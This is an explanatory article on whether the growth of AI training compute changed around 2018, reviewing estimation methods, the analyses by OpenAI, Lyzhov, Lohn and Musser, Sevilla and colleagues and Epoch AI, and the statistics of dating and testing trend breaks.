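# Did the growth of AI training compute change around 2018?

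## What is training compute, and what would a break in its growth look like?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. For the largest models, this takes more than 10²⁵ multiplications and additions. Researchers track training compute because increasing it has tended to improve performance, and because it is easier to measure than progress in algorithms or data. Since about 2010, the training compute of leading models has grown several-fold a year.

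Several analysts have reported that the growth of training compute changed pace around 2018. This "break" can mean either a speed-up or a slowdown, and both claims go back to *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, published in May 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models. Epoch AI found a possible speed-up across a broad sample of influential models, but could not establish it. Among only the largest models, it found strong evidence of a slowdown, though the date and size were uncertain.

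### Estimating the compute of one model

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which Epoch AI's documentation page *Estimation* counts as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do. Older sources tend to use the petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which people round to 10²⁰.

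Developers sometimes report a model's training compute. When they don't, researchers estimate it in one of two ways. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) described both methods in an appendix, and later analysts have kept using them.

One way is to count the operations. In a forward pass the model takes an example and produces an output. In the backward pass that follows, the computer works out how to change each parameter, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Hence the factor of three:

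training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

A common estimate of the training compute for a language model, in FLOP, is 6 × parameters × training tokens × epochs. A token is a word or piece of a word, and an epoch is one run through the whole dataset. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, a forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, one to multiply and one to add. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six.

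The other way ignores the model's design and starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs.

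OpenAI estimated the training compute of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people take as the start of the deep learning boom, both ways. Counting operations gives 1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3, which OpenAI reports as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. For the hardware method, the AlexNet paper reports two graphics chips (GPUs) and between five and six days of training, which gives 2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 utilisation, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days according to OpenAI. The printed inputs multiply out to about 0.0056 and 0.0057 because OpenAI rounded along the way, but both methods give roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

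Such close agreement is partly luck. For a 2017 system called Neural Architecture Search, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 31 from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* compared the two methods on a handful of models and found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is about the usual accuracy when developers have published the details. The hardware method's weak point is the utilisation rate it assumes. OpenAI normally assumed 33%, while Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) says its researchers often assumed 10%, and that difference alone changes an estimate more than threefold. Epoch AI therefore prefers counting operations when it has the information.

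The error is much larger when developers publish little. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. It therefore grades the estimate "Speculative", with a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 31 in either direction, from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

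Errors in compute estimates affect a trend less than one might fear, as long as they are random. If compute quadruples every year, overestimating a model's compute threefold has the same effect as misdating the model by nine or ten months. Across many models, random errors of this size scatter the points around the trend line without bending it. Errors that drift over time are worse because they change the measured growth rate. If true utilisation doubled over six years while estimators kept assuming it was one-third, real growth of 4x a year would look like 3.6x.

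Number formats raise a similar problem. Chips run several times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, and papers often don't say which format the developers used. Epoch AI advises assuming 32-bit for work before 2019 and 16-bit for big corporate models after that, so the default changes very near the date of the supposed break. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI estimates that the missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. This problem affects only estimates based on hardware and hardly explains a break by itself, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single data point from those years.

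By convention, training compute covers the final training run and leaves out earlier trial runs, mostly because papers seldom report them. It is also getting harder to say what counts as training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to training data generated by other AI models and to self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself. An early example, close to the possible break around 2018, is DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero (2017), which used most of its training compute to simulate games.

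### Notable models and frontier models

Measuring a trend requires many such estimates, and most recent work takes them from Epoch AI's database. The database began as a set of 123 "milestone" systems, going back to 1952, that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). For the years since 2010, the paper had 98 compute estimates, and by May 2024 Epoch AI had 333.

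Those 333 are *notable models*. In the May 2024 analysis, a model was notable if it met at least one of four conditions: a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark (a standard test), historical importance, or significant use in a product. None of these conditions requires the model to be large. A *frontier model* is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The compute needed to qualify rises as models grow, but a model that qualified at release stays in the sample after larger ones overtake it.

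The transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows how much notable and frontier models can differ in training compute. *Attention Is All You Need*, one of the most cited papers in the field, introduced it in 2017. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and Epoch AI's separate estimate of 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is within about 10% of that. Google's neural translation system, from the year before, took 79 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate, nearly 900 times as much. The trend for notable models includes both industrial projects and influential research that used little compute, so it can shift when the mix changes, even if growth at the frontier stays the same. The frontier trend follows only the models that used the most compute, so it has far fewer data points.

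Epoch AI has since changed both definitions. The June 2026 version of its *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at more than 5,000 and allows models to qualify on training cost alone. Epoch AI still defined the frontier as the top ten on its database page in July 2026, but later cut this to the top five. Below, "frontier" means the top ten unless otherwise stated.

The database also has far fewer models from before 2018 than after, so anyone looking for a break in that year has much less evidence about growth before it. The June 2026 version held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. This is no doubt partly because developers released fewer models in the earlier period, but Epoch AI also describes its coverage of that period as less thorough.

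### Growth rates on a logarithmic scale

OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. If an ordinary graph put AlphaGo Zero's point a metre up the page, AlexNet's would be three thousandths of a millimetre above the bottom. Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten, called an order of magnitude (OOM), takes up the same height. Compute that grows by the same factor every year gains the same height every year, so it forms a straight line. A change in the growth rate changes the line's slope, which researchers can see and test for.

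Different authors give the slope in different units. If compute grows by a factor g a year, then

OOMs a year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g ≈ 3.61 ÷ (OOMs a year)

Take Epoch AI's figure for notable models, 4.1x a year. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.61, so compute gains 0.61 OOMs a year, and 3.61 ÷ 0.61 gives a doubling time of 5.9 months. To go the other way, start from the doubling time of 3.4 months that OpenAI reported in 2018. A year contains 12 ÷ 3.4 = 3.53 such periods, and 2 to the power 3.53 is about 11.5, so compute grew 11.5x or 1.06 OOMs a year. (OpenAI itself described this as "roughly a factor of 10 each year".)

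| Trend | Growth factor a year | OOMs a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (transistors per chip, doubling every two years) | 1.4x | 0.15 | 24 months |
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 (Epoch AI) | 4.1x | 0.61 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 (Epoch AI) | 5.3x | 0.72 | 5.0 months |
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5x | 1.06 | 3.4 months |

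Sevilla and colleagues give their main trend after 2010 as 0.6 OOMs a year, which converts to 4.0x a year, and as a doubling time of 5.7 months, which converts to 4.3x. Both are correct, because a slope that rounds to 0.6 can be anything between about 3.5x and 4.5x a year. The two Epoch AI rows in the table differ by only about 0.1 OOMs a year, so rounding to one decimal place can hide much of the difference between them.

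### A straight line, a kink and a jump

Write C(t) for training compute at time t, in years. With growth at one constant rate, the simple exponential, the logarithm of compute follows a straight line:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

Here a is the starting level and b is the slope in OOMs per year. If this description is right, developers have multiplied the compute they use for training runs by the same factor every year, and the growth rate did not change around 2018.

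A *kink* is a change of slope at some date T, with no gap in the line:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b₁·t before T

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b₁·T + b₂·(t − T) from T onwards

Growth slows if b₂ is smaller than b₁ and speeds up if it is larger. (Epoch AI's tables call this shape a "discrete acceleration" in both cases.) Compute continues from its previous level but grows by a smaller or larger factor each year. A slowdown might happen, for instance, if money or chips became harder to get. No single training run need look unusual at the time, but the effect compounds. If the largest run used 10²² FLOP in 2018 and growth then dropped from 7x to 4x a year, the largest run six years later would use about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Had growth stayed at 7x, it would use about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 29 times as much.

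A *jump*, which Epoch AI calls a "discontinuity", adds a sudden change of level J, in OOMs:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b₁·t before T

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b₁·T + J + b₂·(t − T) from T onwards

With J = 1, compute jumps tenfold at T, the equivalent of about a year and a half of ordinary growth at 4x or 5x a year. Somebody has made that leap all at once, perhaps because a richer class of developer has entered the field, and others have then continued from the new level. Sevilla and colleagues saw something like this around September 2015 among models that set a compute record, and they suggested that large corporations had the budgets to break away from the earlier trend. The slope may or may not change at a jump.

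Epoch AI also tried a hyperbolic model, in which the growth rate increases over time, so the line on a logarithmic plot keeps getting steeper instead of bending at one date.

The kink is the special case of the jump with J = 0, and the straight line is the special case of the kink with equal slopes. When the data are scattered, it can be hard to tell which of the three patterns they follow, and the choice affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose compute grew 4x a year both before and after 2018, with a tenfold jump in between. An analyst who fitted one straight line through all the points would report growth faster than 4x a year, overstating the steady rate in both periods.

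## Why did researchers come to suspect a change around 2018?

OpenAI published the first measurement of growth in training compute in May 2018. The trend it reported was so steep that new models fell below it over the next few years. Between 2021 and 2023, several researchers tried to explain the shortfall. Some thought that growth had stalled or would soon become unaffordable. Others thought that OpenAI had fitted a single trend to two different groups of models. Nobody ran a statistical test for a break in the trend until the end of 2023.

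### A line through fifteen systems

OpenAI's data covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its chess-playing successor AlphaZero in late 2017. OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. Its line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11x a year. (OpenAI originally gave 3.5 months, according to the quotation in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day later. The difference is trivial: 10.8x a year instead of 11.5x.)

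Better chips explain little of this growth. At the pace of Moore's law, compute would have grown 7x over the period, but it grew 300,000x. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and Google's TPUs, chips designed for AI, made much larger systems practical. OpenAI believed the hardware for the biggest runs still cost less than $10 million to buy, so companies had plenty of room to spend more. It thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

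With only fifteen points, a few have a lot of influence on the slope. DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN (2013) used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate, about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. That was little for its time, and a very low point near the start of a line makes the line steeper. Very high points near the end also make it steeper, and the two highest there, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, came from the same family of DeepMind programs.

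OpenAI claimed that growth sped up in 2012. In an addendum of November 2019, it added about ten older results, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. Compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months since. OpenAI identified these two eras by eye and aimed only to get the older estimates right within a factor of ten. The growth rates differed so much that a formal test would have added little. Sevilla and colleagues later confirmed the speed-up with more data. They preferred to date it to 2010, but found that choosing 2010 or 2012 barely changed their growth rates.

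### A record that hardly moved

In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added his own estimates for large experiments since 2018 to OpenAI's chart, covering seven models by Sevilla and colleagues' count. As far as he could tell, the largest model anyone had trained was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

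The compute of the largest run had therefore doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. A developer would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to OpenAI's trend line, and Lyzhov thought this would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. He concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

Lyzhov estimated the training compute of most of the new models from their hardware, assuming 33% utilisation throughout. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, he multiplied 12 agents by 44 days of training, 32 TPU boards per agent, 420 teraflop/s per board and 33% utilisation. This gave 2 × 10²³ FLOP, level with AlphaGo Zero. Readers found that he had mixed up TPU chips with TPU boards, which carry several chips each, and a commenter put the correct figure at 6 × 10²² FLOP.

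Correcting the error doesn't change Lyzhov's conclusion. AlphaStar used less training compute than GPT-3 either way, so the record is unchanged, and the corrected figure is further below OpenAI's trend line.

Another disagreement about AlphaStar, over how long its agents had trained, mattered more. An earlier calculation, based on the assumption that DeepMind trained 600 agents for 14 days each, had given 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was twelve times Lyzhov's figure for AlphaGo Zero and would have kept the largest runs roughly on OpenAI's trend. Lyzhov read DeepMind's announcement to mean that the whole league of agents had run for 14 days, with new agents branching off from old ones, so that most of the 600 had trained for only a small part of that time. He took his inputs from DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, which described an upgraded version of the system.

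Lyzhov's reading is more plausible, because the newer agents in the league drastically outperformed the older ones, which suggests that DeepMind had stopped training the old ones. The earlier estimate is 40 times the corrected one, so an argument based on the single largest model can depend on how one unclear sentence in a company's blog post is read.

### The price of staying on the line

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's think tank the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked in their own *AI and Compute* how long anyone could afford to follow OpenAI's trend. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop/s-day on TPUs running at full speed cost about $450, so GPT-3's 3,600 petaflop/s-days would have cost about $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth, but chose low-cost assumptions so as not to exaggerate the problem. They then estimated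 the cost of the largest training run that OpenAI's trend implied for later dates.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on OpenAI's trend | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | About six times GPT-3, on the same assumptions |
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
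| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | US GDP |

Cheaper chips would hardly have helped. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, faster than in the previous decade, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027, only eleven months later. The supply of chips implied a similar deadline. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Because the trend grew more than tenfold a year, the deadline would move by only a year even if Lohn and Musser had underestimated the number of chips tenfold.

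The argument is convincing about when the trend would have to end, but it is little evidence about whether it had already ended. Lohn and Musser had two pieces of evidence on that question. First, GPT-3 used 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute, when the trend implied 20,000. Second, Nvidia's engineers had estimated that a language model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days, which would have put it about a year behind the trend if it had been released in October 2021. No one had released such a model, though. The largest real model of that month, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters, and its developers didn't report how long they had trained it. Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend "may have already started to slow down".

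Lohn and Musser also wrote in the same paper that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less without interruption up to GPT-3. Lyzhov had used GPT-3 and the same OpenAI trend line to argue that growth had stopped. The conclusions differ because Lyzhov compared GPT-3 with the previous record, AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the trend line, whereas Lohn and Musser compared it with the line itself.

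By Lohn and Musser's figure, the trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020. If it had doubled every 3.4 months, it was at about 35 in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero, at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, used about 1,700, which was roughly 50 times the trend value and about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

If the trend had held, the record for training compute would have doubled about nine times between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it doubled only once. Between five and six of the eight missing doublings are due to AlphaGo Zero being above the trend line. The other two or three are due to GPT-3 being below it, which amounts to a delay of about eight months. Growth may well have slowed, but Lyzhov's comparison of the two models makes the slowdown look much more abrupt than comparing GPT-3 with the trend line does.

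### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues published their paper in February 2022, a month after Lohn and Musser's. They proposed that training compute may have followed two trends since late 2015, when DeepMind's original AlphaGo appeared. In their account, most models continued as before, while large companies began to train a separate group with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Sevilla and colleagues had data on 123 systems, and OpenAI could hardly have seen this pattern with 15.

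| Group | Models | Growth factor a year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 4.3x | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 2.3x | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, redrawing their sample at random 1,000 times and refitting the line each time. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, they also multiplied each one by a random number between one-half and two. The two intervals overlap a little, and they accepted that the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

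If there were two groups, that could explain why OpenAI found such fast growth. AlexNet belongs with the regular models and AlphaGo Zero with the large ones, so a line from one to the other includes the leap between the groups. A leap of two or three OOMs, spread over the five years between the two systems, adds 0.4 to 0.6 OOMs a year. Together with the regular trend of 0.6, that makes 1.0 to 1.2 OOMs a year, a range that includes OpenAI's figure of 1.06. Companies could make that leap only once, so later models were bound to fall below the line, even if the regular models kept growing at the same rate.

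Sevilla and colleagues also considered the simpler possibility of a single trend that slowed slightly at the end of 2017, from doubling about every four months to about every five. They preferred to split the models into two groups, partly because Lyzhov had found that OpenAI's single trend didn't extend past 2017, and partly because some models cost far more than earlier spending would have suggested. The rough estimates they quoted were $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. But these costs fall over time, which fits a couple of extravagant projects by DeepMind at least as well as a lasting new class of giant models.

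The boundary between the groups is another weak point. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. The rule required a model's compute, on a logarithmic scale, to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published around the same time. They also tried lower thresholds. With a threshold of 0.54, the large-scale group for 2016 to 2022 grew from 20 models to 32, and its doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

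The growth rate of the upper group doesn't depend much on where the cutoff is set. This doesn't show that there are two groups, though, because any scattered set of points has an upper part. If the models formed a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of them would lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. In this sample 20 out of 83 did, or 24%, which is about what one would expect without a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were "not confident" in the distinction.

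If the large-scale models form a separate group, the growth of training compute for most models didn't change around 2018, and the important event was the arrival of the large-scale models in 2015. The frontier would have jumped then and grown more slowly than the rest of the field afterwards. If all models follow a single trend, growth slowed around the end of 2017, but only slightly.

All of these claims concern a slowdown, but the idea that something might have sped up near 2018 came from parameter counts. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón, which found that the doubling time for language models' parameter counts fell from 18–24 months to 4–8 months between 2016 and 2018. This was only indirect evidence about training compute, which also depends on the amount of data, and it covered only language models.

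### The first formal test

Andrew Lohn returned to the question on his own at the end of 2023 in *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), using Epoch AI's database as of that November. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, then compared a straight line with a kinked one on a logarithmic scale.

The kinked line, with slower growth after the kink, scored much better than the straight line. Lohn compared the two using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) and the Akaike Information Criterion, which reward a close fit to the data and penalise each extra parameter. The kinked line's BIC was better by 32 points, and Lohn counted a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Using the Akaike criterion, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

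That number compares only two lines, so it doesn't measure how likely it is that growth slowed rather than jumped, or that the compute of the leading models followed some third pattern. It also doesn't test the choice of sample. Lohn showed that a single constant growth rate describes these particular models very badly. His text doesn't give a date for the kink or the growth rates on either side of it, though Epoch AI later described his result as a slowdown after around 2017.

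The two scores also allow a rough estimate of how many models Lohn had. For each extra parameter, the Akaike criterion subtracts 2 points and the BIC subtracts the natural logarithm of the number of models. Odds of one in fifty million correspond to an Akaike difference of about 35.5 points. If the kinked line had two more parameters than the straight one (a second slope and a date), a BIC difference of 32 implies roughly 40 models.

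In a footnote to its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI wrongly says that Lohn looked at models "within 10%" of the previous record holder's compute. Lohn's rule was far looser, admitting any model with at least a tenth of that compute. If the record were 10²⁴ FLOP, Lohn's rule would admit models from 10²³ FLOP upwards, while a model within 10% of the record would need at least 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI is right, however, that Lohn's rule is sensitive to outliers. Each new record raises the threshold for later models, so after an exceptional record like AlphaGo Zero's, a model that would have qualified a month earlier may no longer do so. Until a model beats the record, all new qualifying models fall between a tenth of the record and the record itself, which makes growth look flatter than it would in a larger sample.

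Lohn also pointed out that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models were lengthening, from about 250 days between the first and second to 500 before the third and 1,000 before the fourth. This is weaker evidence than his test, because compute can grow more over a longer gap. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much. Over 1,000 days, that is growth of between 4x and 5x a year, which is slow only compared with OpenAI's old trend.

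He limited his claim to the most compute-intensive models. He thought training compute across all models might be growing more smoothly at a lower level, but testing that would require a dataset representative of all models.

### Shared data

The five publications that touch on this change share much of their evidence, so they confirm one another less than they might seem to. Lyzhov added models to OpenAI's chart, and Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's line. Sevilla and colleagues built their own, larger collection but used OpenAI's two methods of estimating compute, and Lohn used a later version of that collection. All five also had few models near the top of the compute range. OpenAI had 15 models in total, Sevilla and colleagues had 16 in their large-scale group, and Lohn's sample had perhaps 40.

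They also shared AlphaGo Zero, a very high point from October 2017, just before the supposed break, which makes growth look faster before that date and slower after it. Sevilla and colleagues gave some idea of how much this could matter by looking only at models that had set a compute record. With AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master included, the record doubled about once a year after 2015. Without them, it doubled about as fast as between 2010 and 2015.

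Only Lohn tested whether a line with a break fit the data better than one without. He found overwhelming support for a break, but did not report repeating the test without the AlphaGo systems. OpenAI fitted one line to the years after 2012, Lyzhov compared two three-year periods, and Lohn and Musser calculated what would happen if nothing changed. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines with intervals, but they chose the dividing dates themselves.

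## How is the date of a break estimated, and how certain can it be?

An analyst who doesn't know in advance when growth changed has to estimate the date from the data. A computer tries every candidate date, fits the best broken line for each, and keeps the date with the smallest error. This search always produces a date, even if growth never changed. The analyst therefore also has to check whether the broken line fits better than a straight one by more than chance would explain, and how far the date could move before the fit became noticeably worse.

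### Trying every date

A kinked line is easy to fit once the date of the kink, T, is given. The computer finds the starting level and two slopes that minimise the squared error, which is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. Finding T is harder because the error can have local minima at several dates, so the computer repeats the fit over a grid of dates and picks the one with the smallest error.

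In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2015) tested, as an example, whether US economic growth slows once government debt passes a certain share of GDP. Using 218 years of data, he tried 601 thresholds, from 10% to 70% of GDP in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and found that the error was smallest at 43.8%. Dating a kink in training compute is the same problem, with release date in place of debt and the logarithm of compute in place of economic growth.

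If the break is a jump, moving its date within the gap between two consecutive releases leaves every model on the same side of the break, so all the dates in that gap fit equally well. The analyst needs a convention to pick one, and *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (2011) uses the earliest.

In its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI chose the date with the lowest BIC, excluding any date that left fewer than ten models on either side. Without such a rule, the search can place a break near the end of the data and fit a steep line to the last few points. A ten-model minimum doesn't always prevent this. When Epoch AI resampled its notable models, the 90% interval for the date of a kink extended to October 2023, and the interval for growth after the kink reached 107,494x a year.

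Epoch AI compared each broken line with the simple exponential using BIC, a chi-squared test and 10-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the models into ten groups, fits the line to nine and measures how well it predicts the tenth, repeating this until each group has been predicted once. Epoch AI also ran a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, each drawn from the original models with repeats allowed.

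### How much better a kink has to fit

A kinked line never fits worse than a straight one, so the comparison depends on how much BIC charges for the extra parameters. If the models scatter around the line by the same amount throughout, then, leaving out a constant,

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

where n is the number of models, RSS is the squared error and p is the number of parameters. *Quantifying ASF Outbreak Dynamics in the Philippines (2019–2023) Using Joinpoint Regression*, a study of a pig disease, uses this formula and counts break dates among the parameters.

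Suppose an analyst has 90 models and the kink adds two parameters, a second slope and a date. The natural logarithm of 90 is 4.5, so the kink adds a penalty of 2 × 4.5 = 9 points. It improves the score only if it lowers 90 × ln(RSS) by more than 9, so ln(RSS) must fall by more than 0.1. Since e to the power −0.1 is about 0.905, the squared error has to fall by more than about 9.5%.

| Extra parameters | Fall in squared error needed with 90 models | Fall needed with 333 models |
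|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 6.7% |

A larger sample lets the analyst detect a smaller improvement. The number of parameters also matters a good deal, but for a break it is harder to determine than it looks.

### Why an ordinary test misleads

Testing for a break is straightforward if an analyst knows the date in advance. The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares one line fitted to all the data with separate lines fitted before and after the date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the error by more than chance would. The date has to come from outside the data, such as the date of a new law or chip. Researchers began to suspect a break in 2018 after seeing training compute fall below OpenAI's trend, so a Chow test at 2018 would exaggerate the evidence for one.

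Testing many possible dates for a break makes a false alarm more likely. If growth is constant, a 5% test at one date gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are far from independent, and the true rate is below 40% but still well above 5%.

The statistician Robert Davies analysed a further, theoretical difficulty in 1977 and 1987. Ordinary tests assume that every parameter has a meaning even when there is no effect. But if growth never changed, the break has no date, and every value of T describes the same straight line. The usual chi-squared distribution then gives the wrong cutoff. Davies worked out a correction that researchers still use. For example, *Trends in upper respiratory infection burden among children and adolescents* applies it to kinks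 in infection rates.

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to calculate the test at every date and keep the largest result, but nobody knew how large a result to expect by chance. Donald Andrews worked out the cutoffs for this in 1993, and economists now call it the Quandt–Andrews test. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Their method would suit the whole history of training compute, which has a large break around 2010 or 2012 as well as the suspected one near 2018. Epoch AI avoided the earlier break by starting its data in 2010, and allowed for only one break after that.

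Hansen's test for a kink gets its cutoff by simulation. The computer fits a straight line to the real data and takes the residuals, the distances between the points and the line. It multiplies each residual by a random number to make artificial data with no kink. Then it searches these data for the best kink, just as it searched the real data, and records how much that kink improves the fit. After 10,000 rounds, it counts how often the artificial data gave an improvement as large as the real data did.

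In the debt example, the kink's test statistic was 5.66. That would be significant at the 10% level in a test that counted only the extra slope, where the cutoff is 2.7. Hansen found that the correct cutoff was 7.1, and that noise alone produced a statistic at least as large as the real one 15% of the time. He called the result inconclusive, rather than evidence that debt has no effect on growth, because in his simulations the test detected a change of slope as large as the estimated one only about 70% of the time.

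The example also shows roughly how much searching for a date weakens the evidence for a break. A chi-squared test with one extra parameter gives a p-value of 0.017 for the statistic of 5.66, and a test with two, the slope and the date, gives 0.06. With three, it gives 0.13, close to Hansen's simulated 0.15. Here, searching for the date raised the p-value more than adding an ordinary parameter would have, though the match with three parameters may not hold for other data.

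### How many parameters Epoch AI charged for

A kink usually counts as two extra parameters, a date and a slope. *Trendy*, which describes a program for finding kinks in gene activity, gives a line with k breaks k dates, k + 1 slopes, one starting level and one parameter for the size of the scatter. A jump needs a third extra parameter for its height.

Epoch AI's tables imply that it charged one more than this in each case: three for a kink and four for a jump. (This is arithmetic from the published tables, not a reading of Epoch AI's code.) For notable models, the kink's BIC was 6.23 points worse than the straight line's. If the kink has k extra parameters, the chi-squared statistic must be

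k × ln(333) − 6.23

With k = 3, the test statistic is 11.19, and a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.0107, which matches the table. With k = 2, the p-value would be 0.068. Similarly, the published p-value for the jump, 0.0081, requires four extra parameters.

The same counts reproduce the p-values for frontier models if the sample had 91 models, or 96 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Leaving out those two can make the sample larger because it opens places in the top ten for other models.

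The calculation also explains how a kink can have a p-value near 0.01 and still give a worse BIC than the fit without it. With three extra parameters, the test statistic must be at least 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level in a chi-squared test, but must exceed 17.4 to improve BIC with data on 333 AI models. The kink's statistic is 11.19, which is between the two thresholds.

For notable models, counting the usual two parameters for the kink would shrink the straight line's BIC lead from 6.2 points to 0.4. If BIC differences are treated as rough odds, the straight line would go from a 22-to-1 favourite to almost level with the kink. For frontier models, the kink has the better BIC under either count, and the usual count would increase its lead by about 4.5 points. The choice between a kink and a jump would stay the same, because Epoch AI counted one parameter too many for both.

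The additional parameter may come from letting models scatter around the line by a different amount after the break. If Epoch AI did this, a kink and a jump would each need one more parameter. Another discrepancy in the tables fits this explanation. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink's advantage on BIC implies that it cut the frontier models' squared error by 30%, if the scatter was the same throughout. In cross-validation, the error fell by only about 4%, from 0.53 to 0.51. With three parameters fitted to 96 models, those two reductions should differ by a few percentage points, not 26.

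If a second scatter explains the gap, part of the BIC lead is evidence of a change in how tightly frontier models were bunched, rather than in their growth rate. This is only a guess, because the gap might also come from how Epoch AI divided the models for cross-validation.

There is a case for a higher penalty on breaks. The derivation of BIC assumes that the fit gets worse smoothly as each parameter moves away from its best value. *Segmentor3IsBack*, a paper on a program for DNA sequencing data, points out that models with abrupt breaks don't meet this condition. Moving a jump's date doesn't change the fit until the date passes a data point, and then the fit changes all at once. *A statistical approach for array CGH data analysis* adds that there are only finitely many ways to divide a sample, so it makes little sense to count the date of an abrupt change as an ordinary continuous parameter.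 In the simulations that *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection* describes, BIC found too many breaks.

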